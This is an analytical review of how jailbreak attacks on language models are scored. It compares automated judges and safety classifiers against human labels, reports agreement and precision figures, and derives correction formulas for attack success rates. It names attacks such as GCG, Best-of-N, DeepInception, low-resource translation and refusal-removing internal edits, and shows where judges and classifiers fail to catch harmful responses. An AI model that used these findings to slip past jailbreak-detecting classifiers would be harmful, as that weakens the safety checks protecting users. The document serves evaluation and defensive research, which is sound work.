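Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses from 17 jailbreaks and compared the median ratings with those of several automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, a judge that searched for refusal phrases overrated the responses by 0.48 on average, and its ranking of the jailbreaks correlated negatively with people's ranking (−0.39). StrongREJECT and the classifier from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, were both within about 0.02 of people's average rating.

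The choice of judge can move an attack from the top of a ranking to the bottom. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three models. Translation into less widely used languages ranked first, at 96.0%, when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but last, at 2.7%, when a language model applied StrongREJECT's instructions. Stricter judging does not explain every difference. The DeepInception attack scored 0% with Huang and colleagues' classifier but 37.3% with the StrongREJECT instructions. Nguyen and colleagues did not have people label the responses systematically, so their study cannot show which judge was right.

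StrongREJECT rates how specific and convincing an answer seems, but such an answer can still be wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as maths and biology, then jailbroke them and measured how often they answered correctly. Every jailbreak they tried got past the refusals of the models trained to refuse maths, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. The loss shrinks as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that, across 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the stronger Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%.

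A judge also needs different criteria for different requests. Instructions for a crime may be harmless if they don't work, so it makes sense to judge them by their usefulness. That is the wrong test for a threatening letter, which can do harm without containing any correct facts.

### Judges near chance on flagged responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports far worse results for the judges that researchers now use. It tested five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. A small model trained to imitate StrongREJECT scored the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 that it had flagged as successes. These labellers counted a response as harmful if it complied at least partly, even if the content would not work in practice.

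According to the paper, human labellers judged 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper gives these shares as 78% and 22% respectively, but the percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is about 22% of 6,642. The paper also reports that the number of responses falls as the harmfulness rating rises, which fits the counts. Nearly four in five of the supposed successes were therefore false. A difference in definitions is unlikely to explain this, because the human labellers counted partial compliance and faulty content as successes.

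The team then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges averaged 57% accuracy (a caption says 53%), and changing the cut-off score didn't help much. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

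Judges should score well above chance in an ordinary jailbreak test, because most responses there are plain refusals, which judges usually recognise. The StrongREJECT filter had removed nearly all such refusals before these results were measured. For example, a judge that classified all of 900 plain refusals and 57% of 100 harder responses correctly would have an overall accuracy of 95.7%, although its verdicts on the harder responses would be hardly better than guesses.

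The filter also made the harmless half of the sample unusually difficult, since one judge had already misclassified every response in it and similar judges may well do the same. People labelled none of the responses that StrongREJECT had judged safe, so the number of successes it missed is unknown. The labels can show that a measured rate includes too many false successes, but not what the true rate was.

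Some attacks produced more false successes than others. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request, which gives the judge up to 10,000 chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, Best-of-N dropped from first to last when the team multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that were real successes.

Multiplying by the precision of a single response suits a test that stops at the first flagged response. If Best-of-N produced ten flagged responses to a request, at least one would be more likely to be a real success, so this correction would underrate the attack. The reversal shows that Best-of-N's published lead depended on false alarms, but the attack could still be effective when someone can sort through its output.

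### The same classifier on easier samples

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses and found accuracies of roughly 80% to 95%. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 88.3% of the responses in the first set. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the same classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unaltered requests. The difference must therefore come mainly from the responses and how people labelled them.

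Mu's second set is a closer comparison because it also excludes refusals. Of its 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, 73 (22%) were real successes, the same share as among the flagged responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The best judge, JADES, splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It was 95.2% accurate on this set, and Mu's figures imply that about 87% of the responses it flagged were real successes. The judge from JailbreakBench, another standard benchmark, was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were real successes.

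Judges can therefore do well on responses that contain no plain refusals, as long as the harmless responses were not chosen because they fool judges. Mu's results may still somewhat overstate how well the judges perform, because the developers of two judges in the comparison, JADES and JailMeter, each created one of the two sets. Mu acknowledges that a set may reflect its makers' assumptions about what counts as success.

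### Eight judges on the same responses

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same responses to isolate the effect of the judge. The responses came from two attacks on two older open models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using the 520 requests in AdvBench. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses to the GCG attack and found 48 real successes.

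The table shows five of the judges. Llama Guard 3 is a safety classifier from Meta, and OpenAI Moderation is a service that flags harmful text. The two middle columns are calculated from the published counts of missed successes and false alarms.

| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Flagged responses that were real successes | Real successes flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
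| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| GPT-4o with stated criteria, yes or no | 4.4% | 4.6% | 83% | 81% | .81 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 69% | 94% | .79 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 60% | 85% | .69 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 82% | 56% | .65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 22% | 27% | .21 |

Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

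kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the annotator on 960 of the 1,040 responses, or 92.3%. But the annotator marked only 4.6% of the responses as successes and the service flagged 5.6%, so two raters flagging responses at random at those rates would agree 90.3% of the time. Kappa is therefore (92.3 − 90.3) ÷ (100 − 90.3), or .21. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the annotator 95.4% of the time and have a kappa of 0, so high accuracy is almost no evidence of a good judge when successes are rare.

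The eight judges disagreed on 112 of the 1,040 responses, including 39 of the 48 real successes. They all rejected 918 of the others and accepted 10. Some splits came from different criteria. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the GPT-4o judge in the table treated it as a parody. Other splits were errors. OpenAI Moderation, which receives only the response, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

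GCG succeeded more often on Llama 2 according to the HarmBench classifier, but more often on Llama 3 according to OpenAI Moderation. The annotator and the other six automated judges found little difference between the models. The HarmBench classifier had missed 16 of the 26 real successes on Llama 3, mostly fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation had falsely flagged 34 Llama 3 responses, nearly all of them refusals. After Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference found by OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant.

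Large differences between attacks remained whichever judge was used. An attack that edits a model's internals so that it stops refusing had a success rate at least 58 points higher than GCG's under every judge.

One person judged the 48 successes, and Wan and colleagues treat those judgments as a reference point rather than the truth. Under the annotator's written rule, a response to a serious request, such as one about weapons, counted as a success if it agreed and gave steps, but fake news had to be capable of causing harm. A different rule would change the judges' kappas. For instance, a judge that followed Souly and colleagues in demanding useful answers might reject weapon instructions that the annotator counted.

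### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, recommends the same precision correction as *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The corrected rate is the share of responses that the judge correctly marked as successes, or TPR × a, where a is the true attack success rate. The correction removes false alarms but does not add back the successes the judge missed.

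Gao tested four automated judges on 596 human-labeled responses, of which about 45% were real successes. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Precision | Real successes flagged | Measured rate | Rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 81% | 65% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
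| Qwen2.5 3B | 89% | 6% | 3% | 3% |

The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which seldom misses a success in this set. For the three language models, the measured rate was already too low, and the correction lowers it further. Gao notes that better instructions might have helped these models. They were also small, and the GPT-4o judge in Wan and colleagues' study found 81% of the real successes, so not every language model used as a judge produces such low figures.

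Chouldechova and colleagues advise reporting a judge's performance separately for each model and attack. Wan and colleagues' counts show why. OpenAI Moderation's precision was 22% over both models combined. Multiplying its attack success rates by that figure gives 0.8% for Llama 2 and 1.7% for Llama 3, so Llama 3 still looks twice as vulnerable. But its precision was about 39% on Llama 2 and 15% on Llama 3, and using these separate figures gives corrected rates of 1.3% and 1.2%, which removes the false difference. The same correction still leaves a gap in the HarmBench classifier's rates, 3.3% against 1.9%, because that gap came mostly from successes the classifier missed.

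A fuller correction solves the judge-error formula for the true rate:

a = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For System B in the opening example, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or 50%, the same as for System A. Lee and colleagues adapt this formula from a 1978 method for medical tests. The formula requires human labels for both failures and successes, including some responses that the judge did not flag, so the labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are not enough to estimate both error rates.

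The labels also add uncertainty. With 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, Lee and colleagues' formula would put System B's true rate between about 41% and 59%, however many responses the judge scored. If only 5% of responses were successes, a researcher sampling at random would have to read about 2,000 responses to find 100 successes.

Applying a judge's error rates on one system to another saves work but can make a comparison worse. With the judge's error rates on System B, System A's corrected rate would be (0.46 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or 27%. The two systems are equally vulnerable, but this correction would widen the measured gap between them from 14 points to 23. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a real example outside jailbreaking, in which language models judged two other models' answers to biology questions. Using the same error rates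 for both models produced a confident verdict in favour of the less accurate one.

Fiedler suggests checking whether TPR − FPR is about the same for both models before sharing error rates, but acknowledges that passing this check is not enough. In the example, the difference is 0.60 for both systems, yet sharing still fails because the judge's errors on System B tend to be false alarms.

A correction formula cannot make up for a judge that is close to guessing. If a judge is 57% accurate on a sample in which half the responses are harmful, its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by only 0.14. The formula divides by this difference, so an error of 2 percentage points in the measured rate becomes an error of about 14 points in the corrected rate.

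### More evidence for each success

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged responses to a request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged responses are real successes and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one is real rises from 22% with one flagged response to 71% with five. But mistakes on the same request are probably not independent, because a judge that misclassifies one joking answer about a bomb is likely to misclassify another.

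Requiring several flagged responses also limits the false alarms that build up over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of failures, 50 failed tries per request would produce at least one false alarm for 39.5% of requests. Requiring three flagged responses would cut this to 1.4%. But after 10,000 tries the same judge would produce about 100 false alarms per request, so any fixed requirement stops working if an attack can make enough tries.

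Readers can identify a judge's mistakes only if a paper states its criteria. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on testing models with attacks. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took their definition from earlier work or left it to the judge. Papers also need to state the score at which an attack counts as successful. When a GPT-4o judge rated responses from 1 to 5, the success rate for GCG was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted, but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

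Stating the criteria in the judge's instructions may also improve its verdicts. In Wan and colleagues' tests, the two GPT-4o judges with stated criteria had kappas of .81 and .71, compared with .76 and .65 for the two without. The instructions also differed in other ways, so the criteria may not have caused the difference in kappas.

Having several judges vote helps less than one might expect. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were nearly unanimous on some requests and still wrong, and averaging their scores did not bring them much closer to people's ratings. The paper also includes 41 requests on which the judges do better, with an average accuracy of 70%. The team chose these requests because the judges were accurate on them, and calculated the 70% from the same labels, so accuracy may be lower on new responses. A test limited to these requests would also leave out the kinds of harm that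 judges are worst at recognising.

Disagreement between judges is more useful than agreement because it shows which responses people should check. In Wan and colleagues' study, at least one of the eight judges flagged 122 of the 1,040 responses. Llama Guard 3 alone flagged 45 of the 48 real successes, so a person who read only those 122 responses would have found at least that many. This would take far less work than labelling the full set, and a person would still judge nearly every response that could change the result.
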